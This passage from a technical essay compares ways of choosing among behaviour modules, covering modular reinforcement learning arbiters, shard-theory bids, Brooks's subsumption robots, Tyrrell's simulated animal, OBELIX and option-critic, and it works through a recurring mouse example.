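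Julio Rosenblatt's architecture for robot driving, developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, avoids this by having each module give every steering curve on a fixed list a vote between −1 and +1. An arbiter multiplies each vote by its module's weight, adds up the votes for each curve, smooths the totals across neighboring curves and picks the curve with the highest total. Both modules in the tree example can now vote −1 on driving straight ahead, and the robot passes the tree on one side or the other.

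The mouse's modules first have to convert their scores to votes. If each divides its scores by its own highest score, the cheese module votes 1, 0.67 and 0, and the corner module votes 0, 0.8 and 1. The totals are 1, 1.47 and 1, so the mouse goes Up. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) calls moves like Up compromise actions, which score acceptably in every module but may not score highest in any. The paper notes that giving one module complete control tends to miss such actions, and that averaging the modules' highest-scoring commands can make an agent oscillate.

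### When adding scores is correct

In modular reinforcement learning, each module i learns its scores from its own reward. The score Q_i(s,a) estimates the return, measured in that reward, that will follow action a in state s. The agent takes one action at a time, and every module learns from it.

Dividing a task among modules can save a lot of memory. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a bunny that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. The bunny, food and wolf can be arranged in 25³ = 15,625 ways. A food module has to track only the positions of the bunny and the food, which have 625 arrangements, and a wolf module has to track another 625.

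The simplest arbiter takes the action with the largest single score, which for the mouse is Left, with 6. Another, W-learning, follows the module whose score would drop most if another module chose the action. The cheese module's score would drop by 6 if the mouse went Right, and the corner module's would drop by 5 if it went Left, so the mouse goes Left again. A third arbiter adds the modules' scores for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. The sums are 6 for Left, 8 for Up and 5 for Right, so the mouse goes Up.

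Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed when the sum is right in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). Suppose that what the designer cares about is the total of the modules' rewards. For any fixed policy π, the expected total is the sum of the expected parts, so

Q^π(s,a) = Σ_i Q_i^π(s,a)

The action with the largest sum is then the action with the largest expected total return, given how the agent will behave afterward. If the modules keep learning about the agent's actual behavior while the arbiter keeps choosing the largest sum, the agent ends up with the best overall policy.

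Much depends on the words "how the agent will behave afterward". After an action that leads to state s′, a module can update its score toward either of two targets:

Sarsa: r_i + γ Q_i(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning: r_i + γ max_a′ Q_i(s′,a′)

Russell and Zimdars's result holds for the Sarsa target. With Q-learning, each module's values are calculated as if the agent will do what is best for that module from the next step on, which Gupta and colleagues call the "illusion of control". In the mouse's position, the cheese module's value is 6 and the corner module's is 5. These add up to 11, but no move is worth more than 8 in total, so a mouse deciding whether to come here would overestimate the value of the position by 3. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, found more generally that modules whose values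 are calculated as if they had control overestimate states where other modules disagree.

The error can stop an agent completely. Suppose the mouse is at a junction with one cheese a step to the left, one a step up and one a step to the right. Each cheese has its own module with a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the mouse can stay where it is. If it moves left, it gets one cheese at once, and the other two modules' scores are based on reaching their cheeses two steps later, so the sum is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.62. If it stays, every module's score is based on reaching its cheese on the next step, so the sum is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The mouse therefore stays, and because the sums are the same on every later step, it never gets any cheese. Under Sarsa, the scores for staying would fall toward zero as the mouse kept getting nothing, and it would eventually move.

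Laroche and colleagues also considered modules that average over all the agent's possible actions, without assuming which it will take. These modules make the agent too cautious near danger, because they rate the edge of a cliff as if the agent might step off at random. In the alternative that Laroche and colleagues introduced and called empathic, each module plans as if the agent will take the action the arbiter would choose.

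Modules that add their scores must discount the future at the same rate. Suppose one module gets 1 for each day of work and multiplies the value of each later day by a further 0.9, so that working forever is worth 10 to it. Another module gets 2 for a day of play and gives no weight to later days. Working forever totals 10, playing today and working every day after totals 2 + 9 = 11, and playing forever totals 2. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The totals are the same the next day, so it plays again, and it ends up playing forever, which had the lowest total of the three plans.

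### Scores on unrelated scales

Suppose the corner module's scores are multiplied by 5, so that they become 0, 20 and 25. The module's ranking of the moves and the proportions between its preferences stay the same, but the sums become 6, 24 and 25, so the mouse goes Right instead of Up. This change is sensible if the corner really is worth five times as much as before. But if a programmer has only decided to give 5 points for reaching the corner where a colleague would have given 1, the mouse's behavior has changed because of a choice of units.

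| Rule | Original scores | Corner scores × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese layer overrides corner layer | Left | Left |
| Largest single score | Left | Right |
| Largest loss if overruled | Left | Right |
| Largest sum | Up | Right |
| Sum of arrows | 7° left of straight up | 38° right of straight up |
| Votes scaled by each module's own highest score | Up | Up |

Simpkins and Isbell tested this in their bunny world. The food module gets 1 for eating and −0.1 for each step without food. The wolf module gets −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for each step it avoids it. With these rewards, the arbiter that adds scores did well. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, to imitate a module written by someone else, the same arbiter settled at a lower score.

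No arbiter can solve this problem in general. Simpkins and Isbell summarize a 2006 result by Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas, who compared an agent's modules to voters and adapted Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections. They asked for an arbiter with five properties:

- It can handle any set of modules.
- If every module prefers action A, the agent takes A.
- Whether some third action is available makes no difference to how A and B compare.
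- Multiplying one module's scores by a positive number makes no difference to the choice.
- No single module always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no arbiter has all five properties. Separately written modules need the fourth, so a designer who keeps it must give up at least one of the others.

Fixed priority, for example, gives up the fifth, since the cheese layer always wins. Scaled votes give up the third. Suppose a new move, Down, becomes available, which the corner module scores 20 and the cheese module scores −6. The corner module's votes for Left, Up, Right and Down are now 0, 0.2, 0.25 and 1, and the cheese module's are 1, 0.67, 0 and −1. Left has the highest total, 1, and Up has 0.87. Adding Down therefore makes the mouse switch from Up to Left, even though it doesn't choose Down. Scaled votes also don't show how much is at stake, since a module with scores of 0, 0.04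 and 0.05 casts the same votes as one with scores of 0, 4 and 5.

Multiplying the modules' scores together gives up the first property. The products for Left, Up and Right are 0, 16 and 0, and with the larger corner scores they are 0, 80 and 0, so the mouse goes Up either way. But multiplication works only when no score is negative, and modules for avoiding things usually have negative scores. It also requires the scores to have a meaningful zero point. If the corner module's scores all rise by 10, its preferences among the moves stay the same, but the products become 60, 56 and 0 and the mouse goes Left.

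John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* describes a committee that changes course only if the change leaves no member worse off. Rescaling a member's values doesn't affect the committee's decisions, but the committee may never change course. If the mouse is heading Up, the corner module vetoes Left and the cheese module vetoes Right. If the mouse is heading Left, the cheese module vetoes every alternative. Wentworth uses such committees to represent an agent that prefers to keep whichever pizza it already has, mushroom or pepperoni.

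Bhat and his colleagues considered modules with different and possibly conflicting goals to be the realistic case. They recommended a "benevolent dictator", a special module that makes the choice, but didn't specify how it should choose. Simpkins and Isbell proposed a method, Arbi-Q, in which the arbiter is itself a reinforcement learner with its own reward. Its actions are "obey the food module" and "obey the wolf module", and it learns which one leads to more reward in each state, without using the modules' scores. Arbi-Q learned to obey the wolf module when the wolf was close and the food module otherwise, and multiplying the wolf module's rewards by 10 did it no harm.

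A designer still has to write the arbiter's reward. Simpkins and Isbell gave it 1 for food, 0.5 for each safe step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf. These numbers set how much food counts relative to safety, a tradeoff that the modules' rewards would otherwise have set by accident. The designer chooses it only once and doesn't need to know how the modules work. But Arbi-Q always takes its action from one module, so the mouse would go Left or Right and never choose the compromise, Up.

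Gupta and colleagues used a learned arbiter that gives each module a weight between 0 and 1 in each state and adds the weighted scores. The arbiter learns these weights from a single overall reward. With a weight of 1 on cheese and 0.2 on the corner, the enlarged corner scores return to their original size and the mouse goes Up again. In their tests, the arbiter worked well with modules on different scales. They used Q-learning for the modules despite its over-optimism, partly because Sarsa is hard to combine with replaying stored experience, which many deep learning methods rely on. They argued that an arbiter trained on the overall reward can compensate by giving over-optimistic modules less weight.

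*Decentralized reinforcement learning* (Chang and Kaushik, 2020) describes a system in which many small agents buy and sell the right to act on the environment. The word "bid" is most nearly literal in this system, and payment gives bids a common unit. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the cheese module bids 6 and the corner module bids 5, the cheese module wins and pays 5. If the corner module instead bids 25 for a move worth 5 to it, it wins but pays 6, losing 1. Exaggerating a bid can therefore cost the bidder, unlike when an arbiter simply adds up scores.

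### What a shard's bid could be

Lawrence Chan gave a toy model of bids in a footnote to his 2022 critique of shard theory. Each shard outputs one logit, and the agent follows the advice of a single shard sampled from the softmax of the logits. If the cheese shard's logit is 6 and the corner shard's is 5, the mouse follows the cheese shard about 73 percent of the time and the corner shard about 27 percent. It never goes Up, because neither shard advises it. Chan used the model to show how some shards could die out. If reinforcement keeps raising the logits of shards that plan strategically while the others stay the same, the agent eventually stops following the others. With logits of 10 and 5, it follows the weaker shard less than 1 percent of the time.

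The results are very different if each shard adds a logit to every action. The totals for Left, Up and Right are then 6, 8 and 5, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04. The mouse goes Up 84 percent of the time, although the cheese shard alone would choose Up 12 percent of the time and the corner shard alone 27 percent. This is because adding logits amounts to multiplying the two shards' probabilities for each action and rescaling, and each shard gives the other's favorite a probability of less than 1 percent. If the mouse instead averaged the two sets of probabilities, it would go Left 44 percent of the time, Up 19 percent and Right 36 percent.

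Adding logits fits Turner and Pope's description of bids better than Chan's model does. When logits are added, several shards can contribute at once, a shard can oppose an action with a negative number, and an inactive shard can add zero, leaving the others' influence unchanged. Chan's model has the same problem as interest functions, because a shard without rivals controls behavior however weakly active it is. The last layer of an ordinary policy network already computes each logit as a weighted sum of internal features, but those features don't necessarily form groups that deserve to be called shards.

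In Turner and Pope's account, however, shards bid on plans, which can take many steps. In Chan's model, a mouse that draws a new shard at every step has a 39 percent chance of going one step Left and one step Right in its first two moves and ending up where it started. If the shards bid on whole plans, the mouse goes two steps Left or two steps Right.

In Chan's summary of shard theory, shards bid by influencing the planner in whatever ways have led to favored plans before, rather than by voting on actions. A juice shard might bring a memory of drinking juice to mind if this has previously led the planner to plans that ended in juice. If the shard has never tried drawing the planner's attention to the pouch, there is no particular reason to expect it to do so. A bid is then a learned action inside the agent, and it can determine which plans the planner considers as well as how it ranks them.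 If the corner shard's activity keeps Left from coming to mind, the planner compares only Up and Right, and Up wins by 8 to 5. If only Right comes to mind, the mouse goes Right even if the cheese shard would have given Left a score of 1,000. An arbiter that adds scores can't represent this kind of influence unless someone also specifies how plans come to mind.

Kaj Sotala, who had written a series of essays on the mind as a collection of subagents before shard theory appeared, told Chan that this was close to his own model. In Sotala's model, subagents send competing bids to a selection mechanism, which picks a winner partly by reinforcement learning and partly by which subagents have predicted well in the past. Some subagents pursue goals, while others are habitual and mostly carry out strategies that reinforcement has strengthened. A learned rule can also look like a subagent with a goal.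 If getting angry has often led to harm, reward may strengthen rules that block anger, for example by producing confusion, until the person seems to have a part that wants to prevent anger. Chan agreed that the two accounts had a lot in common and that he should have reviewed Sotala's work, but he found the phrase "habitual subagent" odd because "agent" suggests goals.

Sotala's selection mechanism resembles Arbi-Q. It picks a single winner, so it would send the mouse Left or Right, but it considers each subagent's record of predictions as well as its bid. A subagent that bids high but predicts badly should lose influence. Shard theorists could use this solution to the comparability problem if the brain or network keeps such a record.

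### Does a single reward put bids on one scale?

In modular reinforcement learning, each module has its own reward, and these rewards can be hard to compare because their scales may differ. A shard theorist might reply that a network trained on a single reward doesn't have this problem, since all its shards learned from that reward. The arguments for and against this reply are based on the update rule and arithmetic, not experiments.

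The reply works best for agents that learn values. If cheese always brings a reward of 1 and the corner a reward of 2, an agent with enough experience of both will value cheese at about 1 and the corner at about 2, even if it has visited one more often than the other. The values are in the same units even if the agent learned them in separate mazes. Combining them can still go wrong because of the illusion of control, but not because their scales differ.

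Policy gradient methods strengthen logits directly, and a logit isn't an estimate of reward. For example, suppose a mouse has two moves, Left and Right, and a policy like the one in the example of the baby and the juice, with a step size of 1. In some mazes it sees only cheese, which is on the left and worth 1. In others it sees only the corner, which is on the right and worth 2. After ten rewarded moves toward cheese, the logit for Left is about 3.0 higher than the logit for Right whenever cheese is in view. After one rewarded move toward the corner, the logit for Right is 2 higher when the corner is in view. When the mouse sees both for the first time, Left leads by about 1.0, so the mouse goes toward the smaller reward about 74 percent of the time. The strength of each influence depends on how often reward has strengthened it as well as on the size of the reward. Shard theorists might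 welcome this, since they think that reinforcement history shapes values, but it means that the logits don't measure how much each thing is worth.

More training with both in view would, on average, correct the mistake, because moves to the right bring twice the reward. A single reward signal therefore sets the relative weight of shards only in situations where they were active together during training. In new combinations, their relative weight depends on their separate training histories.

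A disadvantage of training the shards together is that it can fix the total logits without fixing how much each shard contributes. If cheese and corner are always in view together, totals of 6, 8 and 5 could come from one shard that scores the moves 6, 4 and 0 and another that scores them 0, 4 and 5, or from two identical shards that each score them 3, 4 and 2.5. The mouse's behavior can differ between these two cases only when one shard is active without the other.

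*Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) observes that an agent that reuses old decisions in new tasks must be able to change how it chooses some actions without changing how it chooses others. The policy gradient used here doesn't allow this. When the mouse sees both cheese and corner, goes Left and gets its cheese, the update raises the weights from "cheese in view" and "corner in view" to Left by the same amount, because both features were active. The next time the mouse sees only the corner, it is slightly more likely to go Left, away from the corner.

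## What robots built from behavior modules showed

Between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, Rodney Brooks's group at MIT built a series of robots using his subsumption architecture. The robots' controllers consisted only of parts that respond to particular contexts. The robots show how much such a controller can do and what goes wrong as the number of parts grows.

### Genghis, Herbert and Toto

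*A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes Genghis, a six-legged robot about 35 centimeters long that weighed about a kilogram. Its controller was a network of 57 small finite-state machines running on four 8-bit processors with about a kilobyte of working memory. Each leg had its own copy of the same eight machines, for a total of 48. The other nine coordinated the legs or connected them to whiskers, tilt sensors and infrared sensors.

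Brooks added the machines in stages, and the robot worked at every stage. Two machines per leg let it stand. Whenever a leg was up, a third machine lowered it and a fourth swung it forward. One machine shared by all the legs added up their forward and backward positions and shifted the legs slightly to bring the sum back to zero. So when one leg lifted, it swung forward while the other five pushed back against the floor, and the body moved forward. A fifth machine per leg lifted the leg when triggered, and one last machine sent the triggers in a repeating pattern. With these 32 machines the robot could walk.

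Brooks's robot pitched and rolled badly on rough ground, so he added machines that let a leg give way when the force on it was too high. On a test course with one 5-centimeter obstacle, the standard deviation of the pitch sensor's readings fell from 3.6 to 2.3. Two more machines that responded to steep pitch reduced it to 1.9. The last three machines made the robot follow people. Two blocked the walking triggers unless the infrared sensors had recently detected movement, and the third turned the robot toward the movement by shortening the backward stroke of the legs on that side.

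Genghis could follow a person without having a person-following module, though an observer would probably have guessed that it had one. The closest thing was its steering machine, which only changed how far some legs swung. Brooks points out that none of the messages reaching the leg circuits referred to following. Behavior that looks like the work of one unit can be spread over dozens of parts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to identify shards from behavior alone. Still, Brooks could switch off the machines he had added later and get back a robot that merely walked. A shard theorist would look for roughly this kind of separability, but it works in only one direction, because the steering machine could do nothing without the leg machines.

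Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell programmed for his doctorate at MIT, drove around offices looking for soda cans to collect. Connell built its arm controller from 15 behaviors that influenced one another mostly through their effects on the world. The arm reached out when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers, so no module had to send a message that the robot had found a can. This saved wiring, and the hand would also close on a can that someone held out to it.

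Herbert did not work reliably. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, writes that there is no record of it completing a whole retrieval without a mistake. He adds that no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities. Gat worked on a competing architecture at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so he had some interest in the verdict, but he also calls Herbert's abilities impressive by the standards of 1998.

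Maja Matarić's robot Toto had a map made of behavior modules, though people often assumed that subsumption robots couldn't have maps. Toto followed walls, recognized landmarks such as corridors from its sonar and compass, and assigned a module to each landmark. Modules for neighboring landmarks were connected. To send Toto somewhere, a person activated the module for that place, which sent a signal from neighbor to neighbor, and the robot headed in the direction the signal came from. The map was good for reaching landmarks but not for much else, because a new use would have needed new wiring.

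### Layers that get in each other's way

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone tried to build a controller with subsumption and in 1991 published a list of complaints, which Gat quotes at length. Their main complaint was that the architecture was "not sufficiently modular". The designer of a higher layer has to know how the lower layers work in order to override the right signals, and a small change to a low layer, or to the vehicle, can force a redesign of the whole controller. Letting modules communicate through the world, as Herbert's did, seldom helped, because very similar states of the world could call for different actions. They also found the ranking of layers artificial in places, because a lower layer should sometimes override a higher one.

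This can be consistent with Brooks's report that he never had to change the existing machines of Genghis when he added new ones, because adding a machine on top is easier than changing one underneath. The steering machine writes a number into a register in the leg machines. Adding it requires no change to the leg machines, but if someone later replaces them with a different design, the robot will no longer steer.

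*Experiences with the subsumption architecture*, which describes a simulator for building and testing such controllers, lists similar difficulties, including duplicated code and the complexity of large systems. Joanna Bryson, who wrote her doctoral thesis at MIT on modular agents, thinks the rules for choosing among modules were a main reason why behavior-based robots stopped improving. In *Modularity and Specialized Learning*, she writes that the difficulty of programming them grows exponentially with the number and complexity of the modules. One reason may be the number of possible combinations, which is 2¹⁵ = 32,768 for 15 modules that can each be active or inactive. Most never occur, but the designer has to work out which ones do.

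Training might avoid this problem in a neural network, since it can adjust all the parts at once without anyone having to understand them. But this is also a reason to doubt that shards would be neatly separate. Brooks tried to build separate layers, and they still came to depend on one another's internal workings. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for having parts that someone could later remove or replace.

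### Kirsh's objection

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh agreed that robots like these could do a surprising amount. His paper *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991) was a response to Brooks's view that perhaps 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh defined a concept as the ability to recognize a property in many different situations and combine it with others, including in imagined situations.

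Kirsh gives a good example of a task that needs no planning, the jigsaw puzzle. A person can tell whether a piece fits by looking at the board, and a correct piece never blocks a later one. Kirsh calls such behavior situation-determined. It can succeed only if the cues the agent can perceive are enough to rule out actions with irreversible bad effects later.

Making tea for guests is different, because the number of cups depends on the number of guests, and how to arrange the plates on the tray depends on which plates are still to come and on the route to the parlor. Once everything is laid out, reflexes can handle the pouring and stirring. Kirsh's other examples include predicting what other agents will do, taking precautions against a distant danger, and applying advice given from a different point of view. A finite-state machine can store a little information, so it can handle a simple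 future. But when the present is compatible with several futures that call for different actions, the creature has to weigh them together, and Kirsh found it hard to see how it could do that without concepts.

Brooks argued in part that a creature in the real world may have no time to search its memory and reason about what it finds. Kirsh conceded that nobody could settle this without knowing how long a particular creature takes to use its memory, but he pointed out that conceptual thinking can be fast, since a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds.

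*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) argues that researchers had modeled thought on the computers they happened to have, and that intelligence in animals is completely different. Brooks also thought researchers should build abilities in the order they evolved, which Jordanous (2020) describes as Brooks's reason for using layers of reactive behavior. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that can see and move well than to get from there to language and reasoning, so Brooks expected the later steps to be comparatively easy.

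Kirsh's doubts held up better for the robots themselves, since Herbert had no more capable successor of the same kind. The evolutionary argument also has a weakness, because even if reasoning is a small step for a brain that already moves well, that step need not consist of adding another layer of the same sort.

Kirsh's objection is weaker against shard theory than against subsumption. It applies to shards that are mere reflexes, but Turner and Pope's shards can also respond to the agent's model of the world. Kirsh also allowed that a system could have concepts without identifiable internal symbols, so his argument doesn't rule out a neural network having concepts. Shard theory still has the gap Turner conceded in explaining how a collection of reflexes grows into something that can plan the tea.

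### What replaced pure subsumption

One early change was to stop higher layers from overriding the results of lower ones. In Tooth, a small robot finished in 1989, the higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead. Tooth searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. Tooth and an outdoor successor, Rocky III, ran dozens of trials without failing, though with much simpler vision than Herbert's. However, nobody could give them a new task without rewriting the program.

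Around 1990, at least three groups, including Connell's, arrived at similar three-layer solutions. Gat explains the division by what each layer has to store. The **controller** runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall, and stores almost nothing. The **sequencer** stores information about what has happened and selects which loops to run. The **deliberator** does slow work that depends on predictions, such as planning.

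Gat thinks the older designs failed because they stored too much information or too little. A robot that plans everything in advance continues with its plan after something has gone wrong, and a researcher has to press the emergency stop. A robot that stores nothing can drive into a smooth wall, because the wall sometimes reflects the sonar pulse away and the robot doesn't remember detecting it a moment earlier.

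The three-layer designs kept modules but moved the choice among them to a separate part of the system. Bryson's reason for doing so is that a module can reasonably be expected to detect when it *can* act, but it usually lacks the information to determine when it *should*. In her example of a robot patrolling office corridors, the correct turn at some junctions depends entirely on where the robot has just been or where it has to go next. A shard that activates when its context appears is in the same position as a module that detects when it can act.

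Gat adds that a module should detect its own failures. If a wall-following loop can signal that it has lost the wall, the sequencer can switch to something else. Shard theorists describe how an active shard influences a decision, but don't say whether anything detects that this influence went badly before the next reward arrives.

Many robots now organize their modules with a **behavior tree**, a technique that game programmers developed in the 2000s for computer-controlled characters. The program runs through the tree from the top many times a second. Each branch returns one of three results: success, failure or still running. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order and stops at the first failure, and a "fallback" node tries its branches in order until one of them doesn't fail. A delivery robot's tree could be a fallback with three branches:

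- If the battery is low, go to the charger.
- If there is a parcel on board, deliver it.
- Otherwise, look for a parcel.

When the battery runs low during a delivery, the condition in the first branch becomes true on the next pass and the robot heads for the charger. Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren showed that a designer can rewrite a subsumption controller as a tree of this kind, with the highest layer as the first branch of a fallback. The tree has a better interface because each branch exposes only its result, so a designer can replace everything inside "deliver it" without touching the charging branch. This deals with much of what Hartley and Pipitone complained about. The designer still chooses the order of the branches.

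Nav2, the standard navigation software for robots that run the open-source system ROS 2, uses a behavior tree to decide when to plan a route, when to follow it and when to attempt a recovery, such as backing up. Industrial mobile robots typically also have a separate safety circuit that stops the motors when a laser scanner detects a person in the way, whatever the software commands. This closely resembles one of Brooks's overrides, except that the simplest layer takes priority.

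Some humanoid robots have control layers that run at different speeds but don't have separate purposes. In Helix, which the company Figure presented in 2025, a large network processes images and instructions 7 to 9 times a second and passes its output to a smaller network that commands the upper body 200 times a second. Figure trained the two networks together, and they share a single job, whereas each of Brooks's layers was a complete behavior. Robots with separately trained skills are closer to his division by purpose.

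### A simulated animal as a test bench

Laboratories gave their robots different bodies and tasks, so comparing the robots couldn't show which rule for choosing among modules was best. Toby Tyrrell's doctoral thesis at Edinburgh (1993) compared several rules in one simulated animal, which had to find food and water, escape predators, keep itself clean and at the right temperature, and sleep in its den at night. Tyrrell scored each rule by how often the animal mated during its life, so a rule would score poorly if the animal was eaten early or never came out of hiding.

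Pattie Maes's spreading activation did poorly. The best rule was Tyrrell's extension of a design by Julio Rosenblatt and David Payton. Its modules form a hierarchy and pass preferences down to the elementary actions, without any module making a choice. The preferences for each action are combined, and the animal takes the action with the highest result. An action that is useful for two needs at once can therefore win, as moving Up did in the mouse example.

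Bryson later tested her own controller in Tyrrell's simulated world, and it did better than the winner of Tyrrell's comparison. It works on one goal at a time, following a short ordered plan, though more urgent goals can interrupt. According to Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* (2000), this kind of structure can help because once an agent is following one strategy, actions that belong to other strategies are unlikely to interfere. Combining all the preferences at every step allows compromises but also lets every module disturb every decision. In Tyrrell's world, focusing on one goal at a time seems to have helped more than compromising did.

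An advantage of these comparisons is that only the controller changes. But a controller is a rule plus the numbers its programmer chose, and a different programmer might have got a higher score from the same rule. A high score proves that a rule can do at least that well in that world, but a low score could come from the rule or the tuning. When Bryson overturned Tyrrell's ranking, both the rule and the programmer had changed. The results also depend on the choice of world. If food usually lay next to water, compromise actions would rarely be needed, and if predators were everywhere, nearly any rule that put fleeing first would score well.

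Neither result shows which rule a trained network would end up with, but they suggest that the rule may depend on the training environment. If a network rarely met situations where compromise helped, training would do little to teach it to combine its shards' influences well.

### Two robots that learned

Maes and Brooks (1990), in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, gave the robot Genghis ready-made behaviors, such as swinging a particular leg forward, and had it learn when to use each one. A trailing wheel measured forward movement and produced positive feedback. Switches on the robot's belly produced negative feedback when its body touched the floor. For each behavior, the program kept statistics on the feedback when the behavior was active and when it wasn't, and searched for conditions, such as whether other legs were up or down, that made positive feedback likely and negative feedback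 unlikely. The robot learned to walk forward within minutes.

Of the early robots, this one comes closest to shard theory's account of how contexts form, because feedback determined the situations in which each behavior became active. But the feedback came at every step, so the program never had to work out which of many earlier actions deserved credit. The robot's six legs may also have made the problem easier. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, Taylor tried the same algorithm and several extensions on a simulated four-legged robot, which never learned to walk without sometimes falling over. A six-legged robot can stand on three legs while it moves the other three, but a four-legged robot can tip over when it lifts even one leg if its weight is in the wrong place.

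Connell, by then at IBM, worked with Sridhar Mahadevan on learning what each behavior should do. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture*, Mahadevan and Connell (1991) argue that robots learn slowly because rewards are rare, and that giving each module its own simple reward makes rewards more frequent. Their robot, OBELIX, had to push boxes across a room. Its eight sonar units, bump sensor and sensor for when it was stuck together gave 18 bits of information, and it could go forward or turn by one of two angles to either side.

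| Module, highest priority first | When it applies | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Get unstuck | When the robot is stuck, and for 5 steps afterward | +1 for moving forward again, −3 for staying stuck |
| Push | When the robot is pushing a box, and for 5 steps after it loses contact | +1 for continuing to push, −3 for losing the box |
| Find | Always | +3 for moving forward to something close, −1 for moving forward with nothing close |

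The pushing module stayed active for five extra steps after losing the box because it would never have learned to recover the box if it had switched off immediately. In options terms, the designers set a termination condition that kept the module running briefly after its context had disappeared.

Mahadevan and Connell used Q-learning with two ways of applying what the robot learned in one state to similar states. One measured similarity by counting how many sensor bits differed between two states, with more weight on important bits. The weights on the bump and stuck bits were so high that the robot never generalized from a state where it was touching something to one where it wasn't. The designers had therefore set the boundaries between contexts in both the modules and the similarity measure.

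Each run lasted 2,000 steps. The three modules learned to perform close to hand-written versions or better, though a robot that moved at random also did well at getting unstuck. With one learning method, the modular robot spent 72 steps pushing a box, compared with 35 for a single learner that was active all the time. With the other method, the numbers were 65 and 27. Even the best result is less than 4 percent of the run, which Mahadevan and Connell attribute partly to the difficulty of detecting boxes with sonar.

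The modular robot did at least twice as well as the single learner, but it also had more help. The single learner got a reward of 1 for pushing a box and nothing otherwise, so it had to bump into boxes by luck before it could learn anything. The modular robot also got rewards for approaching objects and for freeing itself, and it had the five-step memory, while the single learner had only its current sensor readings. A fairer test would have given the single learner all three rewards and the same memory. The experiment shows that a designer's knowledge of a task speeds up learning, and that modules are a convenient place to put that knowledge. Konidaris later noted that the method also had trouble with larger problems. With 18 bits and five actions there are about 1.3 million values to learn, and every extra sensor bit doubles the number.

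By Turner and Pope's definition, the modular OBELIX plausibly has three shards, since three kinds of reward strengthened its behaviors. But it has them because Mahadevan and Connell set up three learners. Comparing the robots with what shard theorists claim shows how much the designers decided:

| | What each unit does | When it is active | Which unit wins | How many units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
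| Genghis in 1989 | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer |
| Genghis in Maes and Brooks's experiment | Designer | Learned | Learned | Designer |
| OBELIX | Learned | Designer | Designer | Designer |
| A trained agent, according to shard theory | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |

These robots are good evidence that a modular controller can work, at least for walking, finding things and pushing boxes. Because a person chose the number of units every time, they are not evidence that learning would have produced the modules by itself. Bryson (2001) explains in *Intelligence by Design* that designers make such choices because an agent with limited resources is unlikely to find good actions unless something has already biased its search toward them, and in artificial agents that bias comes mainly from engineering. If shard theorists are right, a stream of rewards in varied situations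 can provide this bias instead.

The single learner in the OBELIX experiment had one reward and no built-in parts, and its task required finding a box, pushing it and getting unstuck. Mahadevan and Connell compared its pushing with that of the modular version but didn't report whether its learned values had begun to group by subtask. There may have been little grouping to find, since the learner had only 35 successful steps.

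## Experiments on agents that learn their own options

Since OBELIX, researchers have built agents that start with several blank modules and train them, often with a single reward for the whole task. These experiments test fairly directly whether modules trained together on one reward stay distinct, because the researchers know which modules they put in and can check whether these still do different things after training. The modules mostly did not stay distinct unless the researchers added something to keep them apart.

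### How option-critic learns

The older methods that searched for bottlenecks had to train a policy to reach each one, which in the worst case takes as much training as solving the whole task. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a method that skips this search. The designer chooses only the number of options, all of which can start in any state. The agent learns the internal policies, the termination conditions and the chooser at the same time from the task reward.

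Besides Q(s,o), the value of continuing with an option, and V(s), the value of choosing afresh, the method needs the value of arriving in a new state s′ with option o running, where the option may or may not stop:

U(o,s′) = (1 − β_o(s′)) Q(s′,o) + β_o(s′) V(s′)

If continuing the option is worth 0.5, choosing again is worth 0.8, and the option stops with probability 0.1, then arriving in the state is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53.

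Each internal policy learns by a policy gradient. When option o takes action a, its weights θ change by

Δθ = α · Q_U(s,o,a) · ∇ log π_o(a|s)

where Q_U(s,o,a) is the expected reward for the action plus γ times the value of arriving in the next state. This estimate includes everything that happens after the option has stopped and others have taken over. An option therefore learns to do whatever helps with the whole task, and has no aim of its own.

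The weights φ of the termination condition change by

Δφ = −α · ∇β_o(s′) · (Q(s′,o) − V(s′))

The last term is the option's advantage over a fresh choice. In the example it is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the option becomes more likely to stop in that state. If continuing were worth 0.9, the advantage would be +0.1 and the option would become less likely to stop. This turns the interruption rule of Sutton and colleagues into something the agent learns gradually. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) restates the theorem in the same terms.

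Bacon and colleagues first tested the method in the four rooms. The goal stayed in one doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random place in another room. Over 350 runs, the agent with options learned the first task about as quickly as two flat agents and recovered faster after the move. Its options were most likely to end near doorways, although nobody had told it that doorways mattered. On four Atari games, an agent with eight options beat DQN, an earlier flat agent, on three. When the agent had only two options in the submarine game Seaquest, one specialized in sequences that moved up and the other in sequences that moved down.

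### Why the options disappear

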